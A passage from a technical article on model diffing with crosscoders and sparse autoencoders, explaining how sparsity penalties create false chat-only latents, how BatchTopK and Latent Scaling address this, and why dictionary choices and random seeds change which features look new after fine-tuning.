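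In this simple case, separate latents take up one more place in the dictionary than a shared latent, so a crowded dictionary should favour the shared one. But Minder and colleagues point out that the two models may use the same feature on sets of inputs that only partly overlap. Suppose the feature is active in both models on 60 tokens, in the chat model alone on 20, and in the base model alone on another 20. The most informative dictionary would have three latents, one for each group. Two latents can give the same reconstruction if one covers the 80 tokens where the feature is active in the chat model and the other covers the 80 where it is active in the base model.

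| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the dictionary | 3 | 2 |
| Penalty on the sum of lengths | 60 × 2 + 20 + 20 = 160 | 80 + 80 = 160 |
| Penalty on the joint length | 60 × √2 + 20 + 20 ≈ 125 | 80 + 80 = 160 |
| Activations counted over all tokens | 60 + 20 + 20 = 100 | 80 + 80 = 160 |

The solutions tie under the original penalty, and a crowded dictionary now favours the two-latent solution. That solution's chat-only latent has a base decoder vector of zero length, although the base model has the feature on 60 of the latent's 80 tokens.

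The joint-length penalty favours the more informative solution, because a shared latent adds only √2 (about 1.41) to the penalty on each token. But merging a feature of the chat model with an unrelated feature of the base model would reduce the penalty by the same amount, as long as both are active on the same tokens. This may be why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues find no latents exclusive to one model when they use a joint norm. Penalising the joint length would therefore remove both artifacts in these examples but could also hide real differences.

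### Limiting the number of active latents

BatchTopK limits how many latents are active without penalising the size of their activations. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced it for ordinary SAEs in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each token has k active latents on average, but a complex token can have more and a simple one fewer.

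In the crosscoder version, Minder and colleagues multiply each activation by the sum of the latent's two decoder lengths before ranking. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors and a small term that brings inactive latents back into use. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a latent's activation no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

This removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage, because shortening a useful base vector now increases the error without reducing any penalty, so the feature with strengths 1.0 and 0.2 keeps both. The rule also discourages Latent Decoupling, since a pair of latents uses two activations where a shared latent would use one. In the example with overlapping inputs, the three-latent solution needs 100 activations, compared with 160 for the two-latent solution. A shortage of dictionary space could still favour the two-latent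 solution. Dumas and colleagues expect other direct limits on the number of active latents to work about as well.

BatchTopK still favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, displaces a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. They tried to remove this bias by selecting latents for each model independently. This produced more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling, and the number that passed their checks did not increase. Ranking by joint decoder length did not help either.

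A limit on active latents may also encourage the crosscoder to merge unrelated features, one from each model, that are active on the same tokens. One latent is then active instead of two, whereas under the original penalty merging only frees a latent in the dictionary. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between their two decoder vectors, compared with 90% under the original penalty. More merging could explain the difference, and would mean that some new features are hidden among the shared latents.

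Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried a different remedy because model-specific latents tended to be too active and hard to interpret. They kept the original penalty but reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared, giving each one decoder vector for both models and only 10–20% of the usual penalty. These shared latents captured much of what the models had in common. The model-specific latents then became less active and easier to interpret, but the two models still had nearly equal numbers of them. If that symmetry comes from splitting shared features, this remedy does not stop the splitting.

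### Latent Scaling

The penalty distorts the base decoder vector, so Minder and colleagues needed a way to detect the artifacts without relying on it. Their method, Latent Scaling, measures how much of a latent's *chat* decoder vector is present in the base activations. They adapted the idea from Wright and Sharkey, who had corrected shrinkage in trained SAEs by giving each latent an adjustable scale.

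Let fᵢ be the latent's activation on token i, d its chat decoder vector, and yᵢ the base model's activation vector. Latent Scaling finds the number β that minimises

Σᵢ ‖β·fᵢ·d − yᵢ‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = Σᵢ fᵢ·(d·yᵢ) / ( ‖d‖² · Σᵢ fᵢ² )

This is the average projection of the base activations onto d, with more weight on tokens where the latent is strongly active and none on tokens where it is inactive.

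To interpret β in a simple case, suppose d has length one, the latent's activation is always 0 or 1, and the base model has the feature either at strength s or not at all on each token. Then β is s times the share of the latent's active tokens on which the base model has the feature. A feature at half strength on every active token therefore gives the same β as one at full strength on half of them.

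Other features that overlap with d can raise β even if the base model lacks the feature. Minder and colleagues therefore compute a second β from the chat model's activations and take the ratio,

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both models.

They cannot identify which artifact has occurred from this ratio alone, so they split the base activation into the crosscoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. The missing part should be in the error if the penalty has deleted a useful base vector, or in the reconstruction if other latents have taken over the feature. They repeat the least-squares fit on each part for both models, which gives an error ratio and a reconstruction ratio. For the error ratio, they first remove the latent's own contribution from the reconstruction,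 so that whatever the latent explains is included in the error.

Applied to the examples above, with no other features interfering, the ratios are:

| Case | Overall ratio ν | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage, strengths 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage, strengths 0.3 and 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
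| Latent Decoupling, base model has the feature on 60 of 80 tokens | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. By this standard, the feature with strengths 1.0 and 0.2 is on the boundary. In the crosscoder with the original penalty, the ratios agreed closely with a direct measure of how much adding the scaled latent to each model's reconstruction reduces squared error.

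### How many chat-only latents survive?

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with the original penalty and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The training text was 100 million tokens of web pages and 100 million tokens of chatbot conversations. On fresh text, the crosscoder with the original penalty explained about 84% of the variance in the activations, and the BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88%.

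The crosscoder with the original penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents, and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. The number of base-only latents fell from 1,437 to 5. Since the models and the text were the same, the penalty must have produced most of the difference.

Latent Scaling confirmed this. Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as false if its ratio is above 0.6. In the crosscoder with the original penalty, 2,132 of the chat-only latents (67%) were above that threshold, compared with only one of the 134 BatchTopK latents. Both artifacts occurred under the original penalty. Many chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, and some had error ratios up to about 0.5.

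Minder and colleagues found 109 nearly parallel pairs, far fewer than the 2,132 false latents. Most of the decoupling therefore probably involves several base latents that together reconstruct what the chat-only latent represents. They also looked for similar duplicates of chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder and found none.

Under the original penalty, frequently active latents were the least reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between a latent's frequency and its error ratio. This fits Wright and Sharkey's finding that shrinkage mainly affects features with frequent but weak activations. With BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues found no such correlation, although model-specific latents were still often more active than shared ones.

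The BatchTopK crosscoder also found more latents that appear specific to the chat model. It had 301 latents with scaling ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the crosscoder with the original penalty, and 979 below 0.4, compared with 201. So the original penalty both produced false chat-only latents and left out good candidates.

Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 chat-only latents from the original penalty with the same number of BatchTopK latents, chosen for their high relative decoder norms. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold they tried. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the relative decoder norm also correlated strongly with the reconstruction ratio (0.73) and the error ratio (0.87). A researcher using BatchTopK can therefore treat the norm as a reasonable first guide to which latents are chat-specific.

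Minder and colleagues found the same artifacts in the smaller crosscoder from the 2024 Gemma replication, which Kissane and colleagues had trained independently with the original penalty. About 18% of its 265 chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the range for shared latents. Its error ratios were even higher than those in Minder and colleagues' own crosscoder, though some of the latents still appeared to be specific to the chat model.

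### Do the surviving latents explain the chat model's behaviour?

A latent can pass these checks without affecting what the chat model writes. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues ran the base model on 512 conversations and added the chat contributions of selected latents to its activations at layer 13. They then passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. The divergence with no latents added is the baseline that the selected latents should reduce.

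Adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over tokens 2 through 10, with almost the same result for both crosscoders. Both figures exclude the first token of each response. The early tokens matter because the gap there was more than three times as large as over the whole response, and because the opening words may determine whether the model refuses or complies.

They then ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK latents by relative decoder norm and tested each half separately. Over the first nine tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. The top half is about 2% of the dictionary, so a small share of the latents accounts for much of the early difference between the models.

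With the original penalty, the latents with the highest relative decoder norms did no better than those with the lowest, and sometimes worse. When Minder and colleagues ranked the same latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half from BatchTopK. So the crosscoder with the original penalty had learned useful latents, but their decoder norms did not distinguish them from the false ones.

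These results show how strongly a latent affects the chat model. The latent's activations come from an encoder that reads both models, so the experiment uses information from the chat model at every token. It therefore cannot determine whether the base model alone could have produced the same activations.

The dictionary also misses much of the activation difference. Minder and colleagues repeated the test with the part that the crosscoder did not reconstruct. Over whole responses, this remainder closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. Dumas and colleagues report about 60% for both. The figures add up to more than 100% because contributions to KL divergence are not additive. New features could be in this remainder, where neither comparing decoder norms nor searching the latents would find them.

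### What the latents respond to

Minder and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from examples of text on which it was active. They scored each description by how well it distinguished new active examples from inactive ones with similar meanings. Under the original penalty, the latents most affected by the artifacts scored much lower. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, all the latents they tested were about equally interpretable.

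Some BatchTopK latents distinguish between similar prompts. One has an activation of 75.8 on "How to build a bomb?" and another has an activation of 47.9 on a hostile remark about French people, but each is at zero on the other's prompt. A latent for requests beyond the model's knowledge activates strongly when a user asks for the current gold price, but not when the user asks what determines it. Others activate when the user makes a false statement, when the user asks for a summary, or when the model has just refused.

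The researchers also steered the chat model with some of these latents. When they added the latent for harmful requests to the question "How do I make cheese?", the model declined to give instructions, citing safety among other reasons, and then explained the process. This is good evidence that the latent influences refusal in the chat model. They would also have to steer the base model to learn whether fine-tuning gave the direction this effect.

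About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the control tokens that mark conversation turns. Minder and colleagues therefore replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's on these tokens alone. This reduced the KL divergence at least as much as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents did. Much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour thus depends on information at a few fixed positions, which later layers can pass to the response tokens.

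These control-token positions make it harder to tell whether a feature is new. The base model was not trained on the dialogue format, so its training did not reward gathering information about the user's request there. Suppose the base model represents a request as dangerous on the tokens of the request, and the chat model also does so at the control token just before its answer. A latent active only on that control token would look chat-specific, even if fine-tuning had only made an existing feature active at a new position.

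### Other models and narrower fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on two pairs of Llama models and on two models that developers had fine-tuned further for a narrower purpose. One was a chat version of Gemma 2 2B with additional medical training, and the other was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, based on Qwen, with long additional reinforcement learning. In the table, "tuned-only" corresponds to chat-only, and a latent counts as false if its scaling ratio is above 0.6.

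| Comparison | Tuned-only, original penalty | False | Tuned-only, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

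The original penalty produced many false latents in every comparison, so the problem is not limited to Gemma or to chat-tuning. The share of false latents was highest for the narrow fine-tuning. This makes sense if narrow training adds or greatly strengthens few features, because there are then few genuine latents alongside the false ones.

The zeros for BatchTopK are harder to interpret, because a crosscoder that finds no tuned-only latents makes no false attributions but may have missed real ones. With a looser cut-off (a scaling ratio below 0.4), the BatchTopK crosscoder found 55 latents for the medical model and two for the reasoning model. Either training changed few features by that much, or the crosscoder's preference for shared latents kept it from finding the features that had changed.

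The second explanation has some support. Kassem and colleagues compared methods on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, knowing in advance what effects the fine-tuning had. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents per token found a relevant latent in five of the models, and one with 400 did so in four. Their own method, which reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the models, succeeded in all ten. BatchTopK reduces the number of false candidates, but it can miss real changes, so finding no candidates with it is weak evidence that fine-tuning created no new features.

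### Amplified, moved or created?

Latent Scaling can identify latents that look chat-specific because of the sparsity penalty, but it cannot distinguish features that fine-tuning created from features that it strengthened. If fine-tuning makes a feature five times as strong, its ratio is 0.2. This is below the 0.3 cut-off that Dumas and colleagues use for chat-only latents, so the feature meets their criterion even though the base model already had it.

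At least two other changes can produce a ratio of 0.2. The base model may have the feature at full strength on only a fifth of the tokens that activate the latent, in which case fine-tuning has mostly made an existing feature active on new tokens. Or the base model may lack the feature, while other features add 0.25 along the same direction in both models. If the new feature adds 1 in the chat model, the ratio is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, so a created feature can have the same ratio as an amplified one.

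The published latent for personal questions to the model has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, which a feature amplified 2.3 times would also produce. The latent that detects a previous refusal has a ratio of 0.06. A feature would have to be amplified about sixteenfold to produce that, so this latent is a better candidate for a new feature, though still unproven.

Even a ratio of exactly zero would not show that a feature is new, because Latent Scaling uses only tokens on which the latent is active. If the base model uses the same direction for the same property on entirely different tokens, the ratio is zero even though the feature already existed. Latent Scaling therefore doesn't solve the problem that Minder and colleagues acknowledge for crosscoders, which is how to tell new latents from old ones whose activation patterns have shifted.

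Examining the base model's projections token by token, instead of averaging them into one number, would help researchers distinguish amplified features from those with new triggers. A feature that fine-tuning has amplified fivefold should appear weakly on nearly all the tokens where the latent is active, whereas one with new triggers should appear at full strength on some of those tokens and be absent from the rest. Researchers would also have to project the base model's activations on other text to find triggers that the latent does not cover. A uniformly weak projection would remain ambiguous, because overlap with other features can also produce it.

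## Would a different dictionary give a different answer?

When Minder and colleagues changed only the sparsity rule of their crosscoder, the number of chat-only latents fell from 3,176 to 134. Researchers also choose how many latents a dictionary has, whether some of them belong to one model from the start, which activations it learns from and which random values it starts with. All of these choices affect which features look new, partly because each method builds in its own definition of "new".

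### Competition for places

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that features compete for the limited number of latents in a crosscoder, and that features of a single model are at a disadvantage. We can put numbers on this for the original penalty. With the best decoder length, a latent for a feature of strength a lowers the loss by (a − λ/2)² per model on each token where the feature is active. If the feature is active on a share p of all tokens, the latent's benefit is

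p·(a − λ/2)² if one model has the feature

2p·(a − λ/2)² if both models have it equally strongly

Suppose λ is 0.5, the dictionary is full, and its least useful latent represents a shared feature of strength 1 that is active on one token in 10,000. A chat-only feature of strength 1 can displace it only if it is active on more than two tokens in 10,000. If the chat-only feature is also active on one token in 10,000, it needs a strength above 1.31. New features too rare or too weak to displace a latent stay out of the dictionary, so searching its latents won't find them.

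Their synthetic test had 700 true features (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each model), and 1,024 latents were more than enough for them. The one-model latents were still more active than the shared ones, so competition can matter even when a dictionary has more latents than there are features.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that a dictionary includes one-model latents because they combine several features, but combining unrelated features helps little. A latent that points halfway between two orthogonal directions captures half of each feature's squared strength. If the two features are equally common and never occur together, a latent that covers both lowers the error no more than a latent for one. Combining features helps only if they tend to occur together or point in similar directions. A very active chat-only latent may therefore represent one broad change in the chat model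 rather than several small new features.

To address this, they designated some latents as shared. Each of these has one decoder vector instead of two and a lower penalty rate, so its penalty is 5–10% of that for an ordinary shared latent of the same size. When they then compared a smaller Claude-like base model with a fine-tuned version, most of the remaining latents specific to one model had a single clear meaning, and they concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

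The single decoder vector also makes the definition of sameness stricter. A designated latent cannot represent a feature whose direction has changed, so that feature has to compete for an ordinary latent.

The near-equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model remain unexplained. One possible explanation was that chat transcripts in the training text brought out chatbot features in both models. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues left the transcripts out, the number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, but the counts for the two models stayed about equal.

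### Reserving latents for each model

A more direct way to protect one-model features is to give them latents that the other model cannot use. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, do this with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. They divide the dictionary into one pool for model A, one for model B, and one that both share. A latent in A's pool reads only A's activations and contributes only to A's reconstruction. In their main experiments, each model had 6,554 latents of its own, or 5% of the dictionary.

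Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on synthetic activations with 2,048 known concepts, about 50 of them exclusive to each model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in an exclusive pool, and others matched no concept. They accept the extra false positives for safety audits, where they consider a missed feature worse than a false alarm.

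They then compared two chat models from different developers, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Qwen's pool contained a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and Llama's contained one for American exceptionalism. Steering with each latent strongly changed its own model's answers and had almost no effect on the other model's. But most latents in the exclusive pools did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

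In a standard crosscoder, a base decoder vector near zero results from training, so it is at least some evidence about the base model. In a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, the vector is zero by design, so an exclusive latent shows only that it helps reconstruct its own model. Suppose fine-tuning created 500 features and the chat model has 6,554 reserved latents. The other 6,054 can still reduce the error by representing old features that the shared pool had no room for. The base model's reserved latents may represent the same features, which would produce two sets of latents that seem exclusive.

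This may be what happened when Jiralerspong and Bricken tried the method on a base model and its fine-tuned version in preliminary experiments. They ran into "mirror features", which they connect with the symmetry that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had reported. The method therefore works poorly for this comparison, which is the one that matters for fine-tuning.

They check exclusivity separately. They learn a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to carry a latent's direction across, and steer both models. A language model then rates how similar the effects are, and less similar effects give the latent a higher exclusivity score, up to 5. More of the latents from the reserved pools scored 5 than of the 500 most one-sided latents per model from a standard crosscoder.

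But a high score can also mean that the map failed. One Llama latent represented floating islands, and steering with it made Llama describe a floating island resort. Steering Qwen with the translated direction made it repeat phrases about "the user", so the latent was scored as highly exclusive. Yet Qwen very likely has some representation of floating islands. Jiralerspong and Bricken limit their claim to representations. They say that an exclusive latent has no direct linear counterpart in the other model, which may still have learned the concept.

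The test has another problem when it compares a base model with its fine-tuned version, because it measures a direction's effects. The backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues studied would score as exclusive to the reasoning model, since steering the base model with it did not produce backtracking. But the base model has a very similar direction, so the test would count downstream rewiring as a new feature.

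### Blocks that hide differences

The opposite error occurs when a dictionary puts features of different models into one shared unit. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) studied dictionaries whose units are small groups of latents called blocks. A block of three latents covers a three-dimensional subspace, so it can represent a feature that lies on a curve, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. An ordinary SAE tends to cover such a curve with many separate latents.

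They extended the idea to crosscoders and tested it on synthetic data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model. The block crosscoder often placed a feature of model A and an unrelated feature of model B in the same block. An ordinary latent has a single activation strength, so it can hold two features without loss only if they always occur together in the same proportion. A block has several strengths, so model A's decoder can use the first and ignore the second while model B's decoder does the reverse. The two features can then vary independently.

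If the two contributions are about equally large, the block looks shared. A researcher who compares overall decoder lengths would conclude that nothing in it is exclusive to either model, although it contains two exclusive features. With a base model and a chat model, such a block could contain one feature that fine-tuning created and one that it deleted.

Reserved pools made these collisions much rarer in the synthetic data. Jerpelea and Ananthram then applied the corrected method to two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, with half of the blocks shared and a quarter reserved for each model. They also trained a separate block dictionary on each model and looked for its blocks in the crosscoder. Of the DINO blocks they could match, 73% were in the pool reserved for DINO. In another set of experiments, they matched the two models' separate dictionaries directly and found that truly private blocks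 were rare. DINO looks much more distinctive in the crosscoder than in the direct matching, but the set-ups differed in several ways, so the results don't cleanly contradict each other.

### Training on one model, or on the difference

Researchers can also compare two models without a crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues tried three alternatives on Gemma 2 2B: an SAE trained on the chat model, an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations, and an SAE for the base model.

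For the first, they trained a BatchTopK SAE on layer 13 of the chat model and used Latent Scaling to pick out its chat-specific latents. The SAE had to reconstruct only one model, so shared features had no advantage. It yielded many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder, and these were active about as often as shared ones.

The chat SAE and the crosscoder can classify the same feature differently. In the earlier example, fine-tuning extends a feature for dangerous requests to requests for medical advice. The chat SAE can represent this feature with a single latent. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the base model has the feature on half of the latent's active tokens, so the scaling ratio is 0.5. This is above the cut-off of 0.3, so the latent counts as old. In a crosscoder, the separate chat-only latent for the medical requests would count as new. The chat SAE's result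 also depends on the mix of requests in the text. If medical requests made up 80% of the active tokens, the ratio would be 0.2 and the same latent would count as new.

The second alternative, the difference SAE, learns from h(chat) − h(base), so all its latents represent what changed. In the KL test described earlier, its full reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. With only the latents whose scaling ratios were below 0.3 or 0.6, the difference SAE closed roughly 40–60%, while the crosscoder and the chat SAE closed 10–20%. The difference SAE had many more such latents, but that does not explain its whole advantage, because a version with only 2,304 latents in total still closed 37% and 55% at the two thresholds, and 82% with all its latents.

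This makes the difference SAE a good tool for finding what drives a change in behaviour. But some advantage was to be expected, because the test adds an estimate of the activation difference, which is what the difference SAE learns to reconstruct. The result does not show that its latents are new features.

A difference dictionary can count any change in the activations as new. On dangerous requests in the AND example, the created version differs from its base by 1·v and the amplified version differs from its base by 0.95·v, so the two differences are almost identical. In the retriggered version, the difference is 0.05·v on harmless requests, so a difference SAE could learn a latent for "harmless request" even though neither model has such a feature. If fine-tuning made every activation 10% longer, the difference would be 0.1·h, and every feature of the base model would reappear in it.

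A small rotation of an old feature is even more misleading. If fine-tuning rotates a feature from φ to φ′, the difference points along φ′ − φ. For a rotation of 10 degrees, the difference is 17% as long as the feature and has a cosine of only −0.09 with φ, so an old feature that has barely moved produces a latent almost perpendicular to its original direction.

Latent Scaling can remove some of these false candidates. A feature whose strength grows from 1 to 1.1 has a ratio of 0.91, so it counts as shared. But the turned feature has equal and opposite projections onto φ′ − φ in the two models, which gives it a ratio of −1. This is well below 0.3, so Latent Scaling does not remove it. A researcher can recognise this case by the negative sign, unless other features mask it.

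### What a frozen dictionary cannot find

The third alternative applies an SAE from before fine-tuning, unchanged, to the tuned model. This avoids having to match two sets of latents. But as with OpenAI's persona latents, it can reveal only changes in old latents, and most of a new feature would end up in the reconstruction error.

In a recent example, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, school mathematics, refusals and tool calls. The model's activations before and after fine-tuning had cosine similarities of 0.96 or higher, but the similarities between the SAE latents' activations were much lower. For logical inference at layer 22, the cosine similarity was 0.960 for the raw activations and 0.557 for the latents of the largest frozen SAE.

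Chopra concludes that the features diverge greatly even though the activations are stable. The contrast is real, but even with a cosine of 0.96, two vectors of equal length differ by 28% of their length. The SAE's thresholds can then amplify moderate changes by switching some latents off and others on.

To find out what had changed, Chopra computed the main directions of the activation difference, then looked up the ten latents closest to each of the most disruptive directions and the ten latents that switched on or off most often. But any direction has ten closest latents, even one that fine-tuning has just created. The layer has 1,152 dimensions, and the largest SAE has 262,144 latents. If the latents' directions were random, about 90 of them would have a cosine above 0.1 with a new direction, and looking them up would return a list of unrelated topics.

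Chopra found that latents for unrelated topics changed in every task, and took this as a sign that fine-tuning is less precise than it seems. Fine-tuning may well have disturbed unrelated features, but a new direction that overlaps with old latents would produce the same changes. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could check whether reconstruction error grew on the inputs where those latents changed, and whether the extra error points in a consistent direction.

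### Opposite assumptions fit equally well

Jiralerspong and Bricken's results suggest that comparing how accurately dictionaries reconstruct the activations will not help much in choosing between them. Their standard crosscoder explained 81.7% of the variance, and so did the version with reserved pools, although 10% of its latents had to be exclusive.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, made the opposite assumption. They trained one set of latents on four base models from different developers, giving each model its own encoder and decoder but requiring all four to use the same latents on the same text. On average, the shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as a separate SAE for each model.

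Ognev and colleagues then kept the set of latents fixed and trained only a new encoder and decoder to connect it to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a fine-tuned version of one of the four models. This explained 1.006 times as much variance as that model's own SAE. Instruction tuning could still have added features, because the new decoder could give any latent a different direction, and a new feature that is rarely active adds little to the total variance. They also built the dictionary on English educational web pages, which would seldom activate features for dialogue.

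A dictionary that must contain exclusive latents and one that isn't allowed any can both reconstruct well, so evidence for a new feature has to come from something other than reconstruction quality.

### Training the same dictionary twice

A second training run with the same method gives different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder vector and its decoder vector both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The shared fraction was 42% of 32,768 latents in Pythia 160M and 30% of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B.

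These figures give a baseline for comparing an SAE trained on the base model with one trained on the chat model. Even if fine-tuning had changed nothing, a researcher who used a dictionary like the one for Llama 3 8B and counted every unmatched latent as new would report about 92,000 new features.

Adding more runs reduces the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no partner in any of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1, but the closest latent in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. A clear description is therefore not evidence that a latent would appear in a second run.

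Using the same seed for both models can cause the opposite error. Paulo and Belrose suspect that an earlier study matched latents across the layers of Gemma 2 so successfully because Google DeepMind had initialized all the SAEs with the same seed. Stage-wise diffing, which continues training the base model's SAE on the tuned model, also keeps the latents aligned.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how often a latent from one run had a counterpart in the others with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. About 52% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% recurred in at most 5%. On average, a latent had a 75% chance of recurring in another run. This is more encouraging than the earlier result, but the models differ, and Gerasimov and colleagues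 did not require the encoder vectors to match.

The unstable latents changed direction from run to run, but together they covered much the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space each time, so they were not just noise. When many features lie in one plane, different runs may describe the plane equally well with different sets of directions, just as a map's axes can point north and east or north-east and south-east. Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic example with 20 features in a plane and 80 elsewhere. Their SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25% chance of recurring.

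In model diffing, a feature that appears to be new may be the result of choosing different axes for a plane the model already used before fine-tuning. In GPT-2, the unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones. If the features that fine-tuning adds are rare in the training text, they may be among those a second run is least likely to find.

### Width, splitting and absorption

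The size of the dictionary affects the answer too. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between seeds when they added latents or let more of them be active at once, and more agreement after longer training. Longer training does not remove the instability, though. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Crosscoders for model diffing often use 100 or 200 active latents, so if this result carries over to them, their latents may be less repeatable than those of sparser dictionaries.

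Feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides a general latent into narrower ones, can also make an old feature look new. Suppose one SAE has a latent for refusals along a direction g, and a larger SAE has a latent for refusals about weapons along g + s, where s is perpendicular to g. If s is as long as g, the two latents have a cosine similarity of 0.71, just above a matching cut-off of 0.7. If s is 10% longer than g, the similarity is 0.67 and the weapons latent looks new. Splitting can also differ between SAEs of the same size if their training data differ. Chat logs contain more refusals than web text does, so an SAE trained on chat logs is more likely to split them.

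Feature absorption can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a latent for "lion" takes over that word from a general latent for words that start with L, but only in the chat model's SAE. The "lion" latent would look like a feature created by fine-tuning, and the general latent's failure to respond to "lion" would look like upstream rewiring, even if the two models were identical.

### When is there only one right dictionary?

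The activations may not determine a unique dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data would give nearly the same decoder vectors and activation strengths, apart from the order and signs of the latents.

They prove that agreement on the decoder vectors is not enough. A small example shows why. Let the dictionary contain a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (1, 1)/√2, and let the activation be (2, 1). Then

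(2, 1) = 2a + b = a + √2·c

Both sums are exact, and each uses two latents. One encoder would activate b, and another would activate c. If the first encoder belonged to the base model's SAE and the second to the chat model's, c would seem to respond to a new input after fine-tuning, even though the activation and the dictionary are the same.

A researcher needs a stable dictionary to compare the directions of latents, and also needs stable activation strengths to compare the inputs on which latents are active. Nelson and colleagues prove that the dictionary and the activation strengths are both nearly identifiable if the reconstruction is accurate, the data cover the possible activations densely, and latents that occur together point in sufficiently different directions. The latents must also occur in combinations varied enough that, for any latent, there are pairs of inputs that have only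 that latent in common.

Nested features violate the last condition. In the AND example, any two dangerous requests also share the "request" feature, so no pair of inputs has only the AND feature in common. Features that are always active together on a control token of the dialogue format would also violate it. Chat-tuning may add features of both kinds, and a longer training run does not guarantee a unique answer for them.

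Even perfect agreement between runs would not prove that a dictionary is right. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on synthetic data with 100 known features. The latents of two standard SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with each other, but only 0.48 with the true features. Their method, which makes the earlier latents reconstruct as much as possible without the later ones, raised similarity with the true features to 0.81. In Gemma 2 2B, where the true features are unknown, it improved agreement between seeds only for the earlier latents and lowered the overall average.

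Repeatable results from the original sparsity penalty can also be wrong. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs with that penalty were the most repeatable, with fewer than 1% unstable latents, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately. But in crosscoders, the same kind of penalty produced thousands of false chat-only latents. Complete Shrinkage follows from the loss function, so we expect it to recur with every seed.

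### What a verdict needs to survive retraining

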